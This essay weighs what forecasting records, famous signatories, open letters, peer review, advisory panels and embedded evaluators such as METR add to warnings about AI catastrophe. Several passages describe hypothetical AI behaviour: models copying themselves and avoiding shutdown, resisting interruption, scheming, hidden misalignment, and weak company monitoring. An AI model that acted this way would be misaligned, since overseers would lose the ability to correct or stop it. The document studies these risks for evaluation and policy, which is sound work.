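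Although the two were grading their own work, they chose the less flattering of two ways to average the results and admitted that a graph they had published contained an error. One of their largest misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. They had expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. They did better on OpenAI's annualised revenue, which they had forecast at $18 billion and which reached about $20 billion.

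Their forecast dates then moved much earlier in a short time. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI to replace human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Until then, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest of the group, had given this only an even chance of happening before 2029.

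METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, largely because of AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, in their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of anything from 1.3 to 3. But if its estimate is right, some of the most celebrated forecasters in the field had just seriously underestimated how much AI was speeding up progress.

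### Who saw 2026 coming?

Most other forecasters predicted even slower progress. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem of this kind. A year later the median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI, to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven.

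Other forecasters expected it sooner, but still much too late. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median forecast from 17 people is December 2035 for a proof produced independently by an AI and published in a peer-reviewed journal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in 2025 gave AI a 60% chance of solving such a problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. Todd, who is on the panel, had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

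Some of these figures are easier to score than others. Todd gave 7%, so anyone who gave 20% did better by a ratio of about 3 to 1. A median of 2054 is harder to score because it doesn't imply a particular probability for 2026. One researcher with that median might give a 5% chance of a solution within two years, and another might give 0.1%.

The LEAP panel provides a broader comparison because AI experts, superforecasters and the public all answer the same questions. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, they predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Length here means the time a human expert takes to do the task. The record then was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median predictions of 3.4 hours from the experts and 3.5 from the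 superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR announced that an Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Todd compared many forecasts of the previous 18 months with what happened, and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and anyone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 would have done well. Their forecasts were closer than most, although they looked like cheap talk because company leaders gain from exciting investors. Todd had a stake in this conclusion because he had publicly argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, but he also reported his own misses.

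The size of the error depends on which forecasts one checks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for 2025 were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two others. Forecasters fell 20 percentage points short only on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic growth or employment by late 2026.

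People who predicted fast progress have also made wrong forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that has AI models check its verdicts, had settled five well-known predictions by August 2026 and counted four as misses. One was Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site marks any forecast that misses its deadline as wrong, while Todd also considers how late it was, which partly explains why their verdicts on company leaders differ.

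In one of the most famous missed forecasts, Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there was still a shortage. Headcount doesn't measure whether software reads scans better than doctors do, so Hinton may have been partly right about the technology, but he was wrong about how it would affect demand for radiologists. Medical schools would have made the shortage worse by following his advice.

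The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, who wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. In 1970 another founder, Marvin Minsky, expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The archive collects only failures and forecasts that are still open, so its selection bias is the opposite of that in Richard Clarke's search for ignored experts. It shows that eminent people can be badly wrong about AI but not how often they are right.

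### From capabilities to catastrophe

Correct forecasts of AI capabilities can make a warning of catastrophe more credible. A warning that people could lose control of AI has at least two steps: someone builds very capable AI, and that AI then does great harm. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance of the first step within ten years, and a 5% chance of the second if the first happens, which makes the chance of catastrophe 0.5%. If a forecaster with an excellent record persuades the sceptic to raise the first figure to 80%, the estimate of catastrophe rises to 4%, although the sceptic has learned nothing about whether capable AI would be dangerous. A good record on capabilities should therefore matter a great deal to people whose doubts are mainly about timing, as Hinton's and Bengio's once were.

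The record also weakens one argument for doubt. The institute found that the sceptics in its 2023 study were somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which made rapid extinction seem unlikely. The olympiad and Navier–Stokes results show that this assumption can be badly wrong for AI. Sceptics can still apply it to other subjects, but they can no longer rely on it as heavily when they forecast AI.

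A record of correct forecasts about capabilities, such as AI scores on mathematics tests, is much weaker evidence about the second step. The two sides in the 2023 study disagreed mostly about this step. They differed on how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

People who agree about the pace of AI also disagree about its dangers. In the spring 2026 LEAP survey, the superforecasters' median date for human-level AI was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. Yet 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to benefit the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of the experts. Researchers who disagree about the pace can also share a fear of catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky won a bet with Paul Christiano, another AI risk researcher, about whether AI would win olympiad gold by 2025.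 The result didn't test their views of catastrophe, because Christiano is also very worried. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Christiano warned that AI could take over within six to 12 months and called for a pause.

The persuasion tournament offers the most direct test, because its organisers could compare each participant's accuracy on the 38 settled questions with the same person's estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the data don't support the claim that good forecasters worry more, or less, about extinction. They also don't prove that forecasting skill fails to carry over to long-term risks, because the participants differed little in accuracy and few of the questions were about AI.

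Researchers also don't know how well forecasting skill in general carries over to unusual questions. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers still have to learn how this success declines on other types. The ozone case suggests caution, because Molina and Rowland were right about the chemistry they described but failed to predict the hole over Antarctica.

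A listener can include this doubt in the calculation. The final estimates in the 2023 study were 20% for the concerned side and 0.12% for the other, so a listener who at first trusted both sides equally would start at about 10%. If the concerned side then earned a ratio of 10 to 1 by predicting capabilities better, and that skill carried over completely to catastrophes, the listener's estimate would rise to 18%. If the skill didn't carry over at all, the estimate would stay at 10%. If the listener thought there was a one in five chance that it carried over, the estimate would rise only to about 12%.

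Correct forecasts would earn more credibility if they were more relevant to the danger. The tournament's next large set of questions will have answers in 2030, but many of these are again about capabilities and economics. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. The experts gave this 9% and the superforecasters 1%. A warner who wants to be believed about loss of control should instead forecast events close to it, such as METR finding before a stated date that a model can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If the warner gave that 30% and a leading sceptic had publicly given it 3%, a positive finding would favour the warner by 10 to 1.

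## What do eminent names and respected institutions add?

A warner can gain an eminent supporter much faster than a forecaster can build a record, which takes years. If the warner works at a respected university, or a famous scientist signs the warning, a sceptic learns that somebody else has already screened this person. The university or the scientist would also share the embarrassment if the warning turned out to be foolish, so an affiliation is a costly signal for which someone else bears part of the risk.

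The value of an eminent person's signature depends on how selective that person is. Suppose a famous physicist would sign 60% of the correct warnings they receive and 20% of the mistaken ones. The signature then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and should raise a sceptic's estimate that the warning is correct from 5% to about 14%. If the physicist signs whatever friends bring, the ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 5%. The sceptic can't tell from the name alone how selective the physicist was.

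### One paper under two names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) measured how much an author's name sways experts who can read the work themselves. Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, had written a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. A finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and each was randomly assigned to see only Smith's name, only Inoua's name or no name. Smith and Inoua had kept the paper offline, so reviewers couldn't look it up.

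In the main comparison, the invitation did not name an author, so the author's name could not affect who agreed to review. The 313 reviewers in this comparison made the following recommendations.

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith (Nobel laureate) | 22.6% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |
| None | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Inoua (novice) | 65.4% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |

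The odds that a reviewer would not recommend rejection were about 3.4 to 1 under Smith's name and about 1 to 2 under Inoua's, a more than sixfold difference for the same text. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the paper higher for the novelty of its information and for how well the data supported its conclusions, although they could judge both from the manuscript. Smith's name also made people more willing to review the paper. In other groups, where the invitation did name the author, 38.5% of those who replied agreed to review it under Smith's name and 28.5% under Inoua's.

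Some deference is reasonable, because a reviewer can't check everything and a laureate may be less likely to have made a hidden mistake. Nobody knows how good the paper was, so the experiment can't show whether reviewers were too kind to Smith, too harsh on Inoua, or both. The experiment covered only one paper and one unusually famous economist, and the reviewers were not assessing a danger. Still, they were specialists who could read the whole argument, and a minister who can't follow the argument probably relies on names even more.

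Smith and Inoua both worked at Chapman University, so the experiment measured the effect of personal fame and not of an institution's name. Huber and colleagues kept the institution the same because earlier studies had found that affiliation also influences reviewers.

### Szilard borrows Einstein's name

Leo Szilard, who patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, spent years in a position like Inoua's. The Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard* describes him as a "relative unknown" among nuclear physicists, who gave him little support. According to AI Impacts, the British War Office refused to keep his patent secret, but the Admiralty later agreed to. Two of the most eminent physicists were also sceptical. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) reports that Ernest Rutherford called hopes of practical atomic power "moonshine" in 1933, and that Albert Einstein compared bombarding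 atoms to shooting in the dark at scarce birds.

Their doubts were reasonable, because Szilard could not name an element that would sustain the reaction. In December 1938 he gave up and wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he learned that chemists in Germany had split uranium.

Szilard described what followed in his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*. He wanted physicists to keep any further results from Germany. Enrico Fermi, who had just won a Nobel Prize, replied "Nuts!" and put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent radium, and on 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn showed in an afternoon that splitting uranium releases neutrons, which a chain reaction requires. Fermi confirmed this in his own experiment.

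Szilard expected this demonstration to bring in money, but it did not. A Nobel Prize is little help with an audience that doesn't recognise the winner, as Fermi found when he briefed the US Navy. Afterwards he heard only that a naval adviser had telephoned another physicist to ask who Fermi was and whether he was a Fascist.

In July Szilard turned to Einstein, at first because Einstein knew the queen of Belgium, whose country controlled a large supply of uranium in the Congo. Einstein had not heard that a chain reaction might be possible, but he grasped the implications quickly. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew President Roosevelt, then offered to deliver a letter to the White House. Szilard drafted short and long versions, and Einstein signed the long one, dated 2 August 1939.

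The FDR Library's *Found in the Archives* explains that Einstein was chosen to sign the letter to Roosevelt because he was world-famous and knew the Roosevelts. He had done no research on fission, but he could follow the physics, had a great reputation to lose and had once thought atomic energy a remote prospect. A physicist could therefore reasonably treat his signature as evidence that the warning was sound, though for Roosevelt it was mainly a reason to listen.

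### What the letter achieved

Sachs met President Roosevelt on 11 October. Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about the money, but he agreed over breakfast the next day to explore the subject, according to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*. He set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which first met on 21 October.

Szilard told the committee that he needed about $2,000 worth of graphite. The Army's representative called it naive to think that a new explosive could contribute much to defence, arguing that morale wins wars. The physicist Eugene Wigner suggested that in that case the Army's budget could perhaps be cut, and the officer promised the money. The government eventually paid $6,000. By Szilard's account, nobody in the United States ran any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

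Einstein's support did not make Szilard himself more credible either. Five days after Sachs saw the president, Szilard asked the Union Carbon and Carbide Company to lend him some graphite. The company had expected Fermi and refused.

The large American effort to build an atomic bomb began after British scientists supplied a technical finding. In two reviews in May and July 1941, the US National Academy of Sciences supported more research but did not promise a bomb soon. That July, Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, received a draft report from Britain's MAUD Committee. It estimated that about 10 kilograms of purified uranium-235 would make a bomb that existing aircraft could carry, and that it could be ready in about two years.

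Even this finding needed someone to promote it. Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the head of the Uranium Committee filed the report away without showing it to the scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to ask why nobody had replied, and told Ernest Lawrence, an influential American physicist, about the results. According to Ord, the United States spent about $15 million in the three years before it made a major commitment and $1.8 billion in the three years after.

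Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that the outcome would have been very different without the letter. Roosevelt had already heard about fission, and by early 1941 the committee had failed to convince science administrators that a bomb was worth trying to build. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study by Grace, also finds that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. The Department of Energy gives Roosevelt's approval more credit, treating it as the first of many decisions that led to the Manhattan Project. That sequence is accurate, but it doesn't show that the later decisions depended on the first.

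Szilard already had the support of Einstein and, more cautiously, Fermi before the British evidence arrived. The British added an estimate of how much uranium a bomb needed and how soon it could be ready, which officials could use to decide whether to build one. Comparing Einstein's name with the British evidence doesn't fully isolate the effect of the evidence, though, because the members of the MAUD Committee were eminent too, and by late 1941 the United States was close to war.

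Szilard was right that a bomb was possible. The German project he feared, however, ended up far behind the American one.

### University centres for AI risk

People who warned about AI also looked for respected institutions and famous supporters. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In 2012 the astronomer Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, founded CSER at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

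A sceptic could infer from these posts that the researchers had met a university's standards for scholarship. The posts were weaker evidence about the danger, since Oxford does not hire philosophers for the accuracy of their predictions. The universities also risked little, because outside donors paid for much of the work. Oxford could withdraw its name too, and it closed Bostrom's institute in 2024 after a long dispute over administration.

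The most visible result was academic. The institute gave Bostrom time and colleagues while he wrote *Superintelligence*. It is much harder to trace a particular law or company policy to either centre.

### Three open letters

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute published the first prominent open letter on AI safety, calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial. The signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Stuart Russell, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, who later became one of the best-known critics of warnings about extinction. Hardly anyone opposes making AI beneficial, so signatories risked almost nothing, and their signatures were poor evidence that they feared a catastrophe.

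The clearest response was research funding. Musk gave the institute $10 million, and later that year it awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams, partly with money from Open Philanthropy. The grants gave academics a respectable reason to study the problem, but Musk, the largest donor, was a signatory who already believed the warning.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a much starker, one-sentence statement. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. According to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023), they included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic,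 but not LeCun.

Signing the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* committed nobody to anything, and the company heads who signed went on building more powerful systems. For researchers, the main risk was seeming unserious, which Karnofsky's friends in AI had described years earlier. The statement explains that the organisers wanted to make such concerns easier to voice and to show how many experts shared them. If that worked, each famous signature made it less risky for the next person to sign, so the early signatures were better evidence of conviction than the later ones.

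Politicians did respond to the sentence. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament that September. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted it in October, shortly before he hosted the first international summit on AI safety. But Sunak had met the heads of the same three companies six days before the statement came out, and his office reported that they discussed existential threats. Their private access to him may have mattered more than their signatures.

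The Future of Life Institute asked for much more in October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at the launch, and the institute later listed 71,390, including 5,000 from another organisation's petition. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice among the first to sign, and counts five Nobel laureates.

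Members of the public could sign online, which took most of them about a minute. The Future of Life Institute checks signatures by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has someone review them. Signing may have been harder for Bannon and Rice, who come from opposite sides of American politics and each risked annoying allies by appearing beside the other. Their joint support is also some evidence that the concern is not merely partisan.

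The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed in 2023 but did not sign this time. Calling extinction risk a priority had not required their companies to change anything. Supporting a ban would have meant halting a central project or explaining why they had not, so the missing signatures are better evidence of how much they were asked to give up than of how serious the danger is.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Companies still kept releasing more capable models through 2026, and neither the United States nor China adopted the ban. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported that the institute's 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause, had no impact on the industry's pace either. Most of the 2025 signatories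 had no research of their own to stop, unlike the biologists who signed Paul Berg's letter in 1974.

### When a famous name misleads

A person can be eminent in one subject and of little help in a neighbouring one. Einstein's name had gained the White House's attention, but in late 1941 Bush decided against consulting him about how to separate uranium. Wellerstein gives two reasons: officials thought Einstein politically unreliable, and his approach to physics did not suit practical problems.

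Hinton's knowledge of neural networks is much closer to the subject of the AI warnings. It helps him judge what such systems can learn, but is less help in judging whether companies and governments would contain a dangerous one. His failed forecast about radiologists is one reason for caution.

People also lend their names without checking the claim. In *Einstein's Second Letter to President Roosevelt* (1945), Einstein introduced Szilard to the president but admitted, "I do not know the substance" of what Szilard would propose. The letter was good evidence that Einstein trusted Szilard, but no evidence that the proposals were sound.

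Equally eminent people may also disagree, as Hinton and Bengio do with their fellow prizewinner LeCun. Suppose a sceptic doubles the odds for each of the three who supports a warning and halves them for each who opposes it. Two supporters and one opponent would raise an estimate of 5% to about 10% if all three had reached their views independently. If Hinton and Bengio rely on the same reasons, their support counts only once, LeCun's opposition cancels it, and the estimate stays at 5%. The sceptic can't tell from their prizes which calculation is closer to the truth, and so has to examine their reasons.

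People at AI companies see models and test results before anyone else does, but they also depend on those companies for their salaries and often own shares in them. How much a sceptic should trust them depends on what they say. Suppose 90% of a company's researchers would call its work safe if it were safe, and 70% would do so if it were dangerous. A reassurance from one of them is then only about 1.3 times as likely if the work is safe as if it is dangerous. If 40% would publicly ask for a slowdown when the danger is real and 10% when it is not, such a request is four times as likely if the danger is real.

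That makes the July 2026 statement by employees of frontier companies more informative than the same number of signatures from the public, even though its signatories did not have to resign. But outsiders can't see the internal evidence behind it, and a warning about a product's power can also advertise the product. A sceptic would learn more from someone who had the same access as the employees but no financial interest in the companies.

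## What do peer review and independent assessment add?

Peer reviewers are supposed to read a warning closely, which an eminent signatory may not have done. Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, it asks a few specialists, usually unpaid and anonymous, whether the work is sound and important. Anyone who submits a paper risks rejection, especially if the argument has an obvious flaw, so a correct warning should be easier to publish than a mistaken one.

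Reviewers judge whether a method suits the question and whether the conclusions follow from the results. They rarely repeat the experiments, which could take months, and mostly take the data on trust. They also miss many faults they could find by reading. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *British Medical Journal* put eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it out for review. The 221 reviewers who replied spotted two each on average. In 2015 a large group of psychologists reported repeating 100 published studies. Almost all the originals had found a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats did.

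### One paper, two committees

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two separate committees judge the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. This figure understates their disagreement about which papers to accept, because most submissions are rejected and two committees can easily agree on those. According to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they agreed on only about half of the papers they accepted, compared with the 23.5% expected if they had chosen at random.

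Cortes and Lawrence later counted the papers' citations. The reviewers' scores predicted citations for rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, but not for accepted papers. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with about a tenth of its submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on whether to accept 23.0% of the duplicated papers, when random choice would have produced disagreement on about 35%. The figure falls to 16.0% if some borderline decisions count as agreement. With an acceptance rate of 22.7%, a paper that one committee accepted had about a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with about 15% for a paper that one committee rejected.

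Acceptance by one committee made a second committee's approval about three times as likely. This figure measures agreement among specialists, who can all make the same mistake. In 2009, a panel of AI scientists largely agreed that an intelligence explosion was unlikely, and within five years some of them had changed their minds about the pace of AI.

### From forum posts to *Science*

Holden Karnofsky complained in 2011 that the Singularity Institute had published little. The institute issued many of its own reports, and much of the debate about AI risk took place on LessWrong, an online forum. Commenters there often criticised arguments at length, but no editor could require authors to answer the criticisms before publication.

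Some of this work began to reach machine learning venues in about 2016, when Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute published a conference paper on how to interrupt a learning system without teaching it to resist interruption. In 2021 NeurIPS accepted *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, in which Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in certain mathematical settings, the best strategy for most goals is to keep many options open. Reviewers could check the proof but could not settle whether it applied to real AI, because training does not produce perfectly optimal strategies. Turner later warned that people were reading too much into the result.

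The most prominent publication is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors published in *Science* in May 2024. They warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI, and urged large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They had posted an earlier version online the previous October. *Science* published the article in its Policy Forum, a section for policy arguments rather than new experiments. A sceptic could infer that the editors thought the warning deserved attention, but the article contained no new measurement of the danger.

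There is little sign that publication in *Science* changed sceptics' minds. Yann LeCun continued to dismiss the risk. Two months after the article, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI were too unreliable to guide policy, because they rest on neither past cases nor a theory from which to calculate the probability. That objection applies equally to estimates on a forum and in a famous journal.

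Peer review may have helped more by changing what researchers did than by endorsing their results. Reviewers can demand the control conditions that Summerfield and colleagues found missing from research on AI scheming. Other groups had reproduced the insecure-code results before *Nature* published a version of them, so the journal's approval added little for specialists.

### When papers become cheap

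A published paper has been informative partly because it was hard to write a plausible one without understanding the subject. Suppose reviewers accept 50% of sound papers and 10% of unsound ones, so acceptance favors soundness by a likelihood ratio of 5. If AI lets someone produce five unsound papers with the effort one used to take, and the decisions are independent, that person has a 41% chance of getting at least one accepted. A careful author with a single sound paper has a 50% chance. Having published then favors the careful author by a ratio of only about 1.2, even though the reviewers are as accurate as before.

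The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, said in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that the conference had adopted experimental rules for 2027 because AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each must include a video of an author explaining the work.

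The video comes closest to meeting Spence's separating condition, because an author who understands a proof can explain it in an afternoon, while one who doesn't may not be able to explain it at all. Publishing the submissions also penalizes errors, because colleagues can see a bad paper even if the committee rejects it. The limit alone would achieve less, since five attempts were enough to produce the 41% in the example.

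The public list had 1,665 submissions in November 2026, up from about 800. The new rules did not prevent this increase, though it might have been larger without them.

ICLR, another large machine learning conference, chose a different restriction for 2027. It allows each author 20 papers, but only one if the author has never published at a major conference in AI or a related field. This should stop newcomers from flooding the conference. But because it uses past publications as a signal, it falls hardest on outsiders, who gave most of the early warnings about AI.

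### Panels that advise governments

Reviewers judge papers one at a time, but ministers need an overall assessment of hundreds. Governments have often asked a standing panel to provide one. The table compares three examples: the panels that advise the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain.

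| | Montreal Protocol panels, from 1988 | IPCC, from 1988 | International AI Safety Report, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | The UN Environment Programme set up the panels and admitted only qualified experts | Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and an elected bureau selects them | The chair, Yoshua Bengio, leads a team of independent writers |
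| What governments do | They receive the findings but cannot censor them | They approve the summary for policymakers line by line | About 30 countries nominate advisers, who comment on drafts; the writers decide |
| What followed | Governments tightened the treaty repeatedly | Two major climate agreements, in 1992 and 2015, but emissions kept rising | Discussion at summits, but no binding agreement |

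Line-by-line approval is slow and gives every government a chance to soften the wording. But a government that has approved a sentence finds it awkward to call it alarmist later. The IPCC therefore gets a commitment from its most sceptical members that the other two arrangements lack.

The Montreal panels had the most visible influence. Andersen and colleagues count five amendments to the treaty and six adjustments to its timetable between 1990 and 2016. The technology panel's experts from industry and the military came mainly from organisations that had already promised to stop using the chemicals. They knew which substitutes worked, so they could tell governments how fast a phase-out could go. But a company that still opposed controls could complain that the panel had been chosen from supporters of controls. The Ozone Trends Panel was harder to dismiss on those grounds, since it included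 a DuPont scientist while DuPont was still making CFCs.

The quality of the panels cannot explain the whole difference between ozone and climate. The IPCC's evidence is also strong, but fossil fuels are far harder to replace than CFCs. The ozone panels also reported to the members of a treaty, who met regularly and could change the controls straight away.

The AI report is not tied to a treaty and makes no policy recommendations. Its first full edition, by 96 experts, came out in January 2025. It reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, others thought it likely, and others thought it improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. This was an honest account of the field, but it gave sceptics little reason to change their minds. Less than two weeks later, US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future,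 and the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. When the second edition appeared in February 2026, Bengio confirmed to *Time* that the United States had not backed it this time.

Bengio is also one of the best-known people warning about AI, which makes the report less independent of the warners than it would ideally be. The authors tried to correct for this by consulting people who disagreed with him. Narayanan and Thomas Dietterich, who had objected to the survey questions about extinction, were both senior advisers on the 2024 interim edition.

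### METR's review of Anthropic

Panels mostly assess published evidence, but the most important evidence about advanced AI is often inside the companies that build it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the company's models was low, up from its previous rating of very low. It made three separate claims in support: that the models probably have no strong abilities they could use covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if a model did misbehave. The report also includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, which is not independent because Claude is Anthropic's own AI.

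In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk as of July was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They relied less on the safeguards or on the training meant to align the models. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic left out of its public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

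The models' capabilities are growing quickly, so the reassurance will not last long. METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Suppose the methods would produce a rating of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is higher. A "low" rating would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 in favour of safety, so it should barely reassure anyone who was already worried.

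Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or stop its publication. The company redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But even an unused veto is a problem, because an evaluator may soften its wording to avoid it.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is more informative than that of an evaluator who always approves, because METR had criticised Anthropic before. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 edition, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models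 had been low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model could do harm while only the company's own staff are using it. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring, which nobody can assess by testing the model alone.

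On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of employees. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions. It says evaluators should not hold shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially.

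METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled. The estimate fell to 1.4 times the earlier rate when METR included other developers' models. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and taken no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers can compare the two estimates, but they cannot weigh the redacted evidence for themselves.

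Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other AI developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, much like the one that led American advisers to ask for redacted papers on H5N1, but redaction has the same drawback here. METR could check the evidence, while everyone else has to trust METR. METR is at least allowed to disclose the redactions and explain whether its conclusions depended on them, which helps readers see how much they have to take on trust.

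Some critics think METR has not earned that trust. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has, and that its personal ties would disqualify a financial auditor. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees.

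Gyges is right about authority, because a bank supervisor has legal powers and METR can only publish its findings. The ties give a sceptic reason to discount METR's reassurances, but they make its criticisms more believable, since its staff had social reasons to keep quiet.

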